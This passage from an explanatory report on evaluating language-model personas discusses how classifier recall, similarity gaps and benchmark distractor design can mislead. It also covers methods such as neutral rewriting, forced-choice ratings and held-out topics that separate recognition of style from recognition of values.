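Recall was lowest, at about 30%, for the chair, Jerome Powell, and the centrist governors. It was highest, at 93%, for Jeffrey Schmid, president of the Kansas City bank. Part of the reason may be that a member in the middle of the range from dove to hawk can have answers misattributed to neighbours on both sides, while a member at either end has neighbours on only one. In a simple model, the 17 members are evenly spaced along a line, their answers scatter around their positions, and the classifier assigns each answer to the nearest member. If it recognises the middle members 30% of the time, it will recognise the two at the ends 65% of the time.

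Geometry can't fully explain the low recall, though. On such a line, about two-thirds of a middle member's errors would go to the two adjacent members, but the actual errors were spread widely. Helm and Dassori attribute the low recall to the centrists' role as consensus voices. A chair who speaks for the whole committee will say things that many members also say.

Schmid's score may also be high because the classifier recognised repeated statements. His record contains only 83 statements, and three for each of 30 questions makes 90, so some must have appeared more than once. Powell's record has 9,855, which makes repetition much less likely.

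*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) found that simulated survey respondents were most accurate, at about 0.75, for people with common answer patterns on questions where people mostly agree. A generic answer is often right for such a person, but it is also right for many others, so it is hard to attribute to any one of them.

A developer who wants to teach a moderate value system should therefore expect lower recall than for an extreme one, even if training works perfectly. As with countries, the fair baseline is how often the same test identifies real moderates.

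Better questions can also help. All 30 of Helm and Dassori's questions begin "Do you believe", and a moderate can answer many of them by saying that both sides matter. Asking for an amount would force a more specific answer. For example, a question could ask how much extra unemployment would be acceptable to bring inflation down from 4% to 2%. A hawk would name a high figure, a dove a low one and a centrist one in between. The subject of the question also matters. In a separate set of 72 questions, single questions about priorities recovered the members' order better (an average τ of 0.30) than single questions about timing and tactics (0.16).

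### The nearest persona matters more than the average

Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026), in *Back in Style*, measured how well eight simulated customers differed in their way of writing. The personas included an anxious inquirer, a social chatterbox and a vague storyteller, and all of them went through the same customer-service scenarios. The researchers represented each conversation by its short sequences of letters, a standard method for identifying authors, and calculated the similarity of every pair of conversations. For each persona, they then reported

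gap = average similarity among its own conversations − average similarity to all other personas' conversations

Konnelly and colleagues report that the chatterbox and storyteller personas collapsed toward one another in every model except Claude Haiku 4.5. Yet GPT-5 mini had a positive gap for both, +0.080 for the chatterbox and +0.135 for the storyteller, and a positive gap is supposed to mean that the persona is distinct.

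The problem doesn't show up in the average because each of these two personas is easy to tell apart from six of the seven others. The first three rows of the table are the reported figures for GPT-5 mini. The fourth row assumes that the two personas are as similar to each other as each is to itself on average, and the last two rows follow from that assumption.

| | Chatterbox | Storyteller |
|---|---|---|
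| Similarity among its own conversations | 0.538 | 0.614 |
| Average similarity to all seven others | 0.458 | 0.478 |
| Reported gap | +0.080 | +0.135 |
| Assumed similarity to each other | 0.576 | 0.576 |
| Average similarity to the remaining six | 0.438 | 0.462 |
| Gap to each other | −0.038 | +0.038 |

The gaps between the two personas average zero, so this measure couldn't separate them. Both reported gaps would still be clearly positive, though. With 50 personas instead of eight, one indistinguishable neighbour would hardly change the average. An evaluator should therefore report the gap to the nearest persona and name that persona, just as the specificity margin uses the neighbour with the largest lift.

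A persona can have a low gap without having a close neighbour if, like the centrists, it has little that is distinctive. The tech-savvy expert and the busy multitasker had negative gaps in every model. Konnelly and colleagues defined these two mainly by what they leave out, such as small talk and hedging, so their conversations had few features to recognise.

GPT-5 mini's personas also became easier to tell apart when Konnelly and colleagues changed the instructions. The new instructions replaced adjectives and example phrases with specific rates of features such as hedging, politeness and filler words, and added rules against sounding like an assistant. The probability that two conversations by the same persona were more similar than two by different personas rose from 0.45 to 0.64, where chance is 0.5. Gemini models stayed below 0.5 with either kind of instruction. These results don't show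 whether the personas differed in values, because the measure responds only to spelling, word endings and common words.

### Where the wrong options come from

*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reverses the attribution test. A model reads a person's earlier messages and picks which of four replies that person wrote, so random guessing would score 25%. The wrong options come from a different source in each of the benchmark's three parts.

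- For 2,000 users of a Chinese microblog, the wrong options are real replies by other users to similar posts.
- For 2,500 tasks from the messaging app Telegram, the paper gives two accounts. One passage describes real replies from similar conversations, and another says that GPT-5 wrote the wrong options.
- For 1,187 lines from eight novels, a language model wrote what three other characters might have said in the same scene.

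The table gives the percentage of correct choices for five of the seven models.

| Model | Microblog | Telegram | Novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.9 | 41.2 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.3 | 39.2 | 63.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.6 | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GPT-5 | 46.9 | 77.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.9 | 84.4 | 90.2 |

The models did worst where the wrong options were certainly written by real people. In the novels, only the correct line is the novelist's own, so a model could choose it because the other three read like imitations. The model may also have memorized the line, since the novels are freely available online. The three parts also differ in language and subject, so the wrong options may not explain the whole gap in scores. On 50 of the microblog questions, three human annotators averaged 64% and GPT-5 scored 60%, which suggests that many of these questions are hard for people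 as well as models.

The microblog part would probably have been even harder if Du and colleagues had not filtered its questions. They ranked the candidate questions by how much closer the true reply was to the user's persona than the most similar wrong option, and kept the top 2,000. This sensibly removes ambiguous questions, but it also removes the users who are most like someone else.

Randomly chosen wrong options have a similar effect. Suppose a model can always tell a persona from dissimilar users but can only guess between it and a close neighbour. If one user in 50 is a close neighbour, three random wrong options will include one in about 6% of questions, and the model will score 97%. If every question includes exactly one close neighbour, the same model will score 50%. With three close neighbours, it will score 25%, which is chance. A score on a persona benchmark therefore means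 little without a description of the wrong options.

*Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports newer TwinVoice results on a sample of 100 questions. GPT-5.4 scored 64% and GPT-5 nano 23%. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters scored 43% before training and 61% after training with written feedback on its answers. With so few questions, each score has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, so the 3-point gap between GPT-5.4 and the trained model is too small to rank them.

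Some of the Qwen model's gain may come from skill at the question format. Its training questions, which GPT-5.4 mini drafted, came partly from Telegram and old novels, as the test questions do. A model trained on such questions could learn to spot machine-written options. Testing it with wrong options written by people would show whether it had learned more than that.

### Recognising the voice but not the values

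Even a perfect score at telling similar personas apart would not show whether the judge had recognised their values or other traits, such as tone. Suppose ten personas differ in tone and favourite subjects but always give the same advice. A classifier could identify the right one every time, although all ten express the same generic values. TwinVoice's Telegram prompt encourages this kind of recognition because it instructs the model to choose by "writing style, tone, and expression habits".

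People can also confuse tone with values when they judge simulations of themselves. In *AI and My Values* (2026), 20 participants judged personas built from their own chats or from their answers to a questionnaire on Schwartz's values. The questionnaire personas often reproduced a participant's reasoning about values but lacked personal detail, while many participants thought the chat personas captured their tone. Participants commented on style more than any other theme. The paper warns that a response could "sound like me" because of its tone while misrepresenting the person's values, or the reverse. Participants easily recognised a persona designed to be their opposite, but that is the least demanding comparison.

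The central bankers are a partial exception. Before building the personas, Helm and Dassori had a language model reduce each passage to a one-sentence statement of the speaker's position. This removed much of the members' own phrasing but kept their favourite subjects. A classifier might recognise a member who brings up wage growth in every answer without detecting how much that member cares about it.

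### Removing style and topic

An evaluator can test for this by having another model rewrite every response in the same plain style and then repeating the attribution test. If recall among ten personas falls from 60% to 25%, where chance is 10%, then 35 of the original 50 points above chance depended on something that the rewriting removed. The evaluator should retrain the classifier on the rewritten responses, because otherwise some of the fall may come from the text being unfamiliar to it. Someone also has to check that each rewritten response still makes the same decision for the same reasons.

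*Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs* (Arefin and Hammad, 2026) shows how much neutral rewriting can weaken a model's imitation of individual users. Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrased tweets in the style of 250 users, based on each user's earlier tweets. Two other models compared the paraphrases with the users' real tweets and preferred the paraphrases 49.7% of the time, close to an even split. When the earlier tweets were first rewritten in neutral language, this fell to 13.0%, although the judge models found that 94.8% of the meaning had survived.

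Arefin and Hammad neutralised the examples the model imitated rather than its output, and they removed personal details and cultural references along with slang. The fall therefore combines the effects of style and content, so this is not quite the test an evaluator of values needs. The result still shows that a persona can lose most of its likeness to a person while keeping nearly all of the meaning.

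Another check is to ask for choices or ratings and ignore any text. A bare "A" or "7" has no tone, so a classifier that identifies personas from these answers must be using the choices or ratings themselves. In *Agreement Is Not Fidelity*, Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad (2026) collected both ratings and comments from simulated viewers. They described the viewers on short cards, based on the records of real raters, and had Qwen2-VL 7B respond to photographs and paintings as each viewer, with a score and a one-sentence comment.

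They masked the words from the cards in the comments, then trained a classifier to infer the viewers' attributes from what remained. Given one random viewer with an attribute and one without, the classifier ranked them correctly 58–70% of the time, where chance is 50%, so the comments still carried traces of the persona. But on one set of photographs, the simulated ratings differed between groups in the opposite direction from the real ratings. An evaluator who looked only at the comments would have concluded that the personas worked.

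In the ratings of paintings, differences between simulated groups with more and less interest in art agreed with the real differences at 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. After the researchers removed the average difference between each pair of groups, agreement fell to 0.03. The model had learned roughly which groups give higher scores, but almost nothing about which paintings each group prefers. A persona can have the same fault with values if it sounds more caring on every question but keeps the same priorities when two people's interests conflict.

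This was a test of taste in one fairly small model, so the figures may not apply to values in current models. But *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* reports a similar result. In all nine subject areas, the simulated answers almost completely failed to reproduce the clusters of similar answers found among real respondents.

Forced-choice tests can't fully replace conversational ones, because a model may keep a persona in one and not in the other. In *AgentPersonaBench*, the median pass rate for food preferences fell from 81.2% in surveys to 49.3% in chats, where other people's suggestions easily swayed the models. Values were more stable, but a developer whose model will mostly chat should test it in chats as well.

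To guard against a classifier that recognises personas by their favourite subjects, the evaluator can hold out topics, training the classifier on answers about some and testing it on others. Leave-one-query-out testing is a weaker version of this, because similar questions can remain in the training set. For example, Helm and Dassori include one question on whether low inflation should take priority over maximum employment and another on whether reducing inflation should take priority over low unemployment. A classifier tested on one has already been trained on each persona's answer to the other.

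*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* uses a stricter design. It estimates the effects of 57 persona attributes on some questions, tests the estimates on others from the same pool, and then tests them again on 45 new questions. For the central bankers, an evaluator could leave out every question about asset bubbles and financial stability, train the classifier on the rest, and check whether it still recognises the members. Multiple-choice answers would also remove differences in style.
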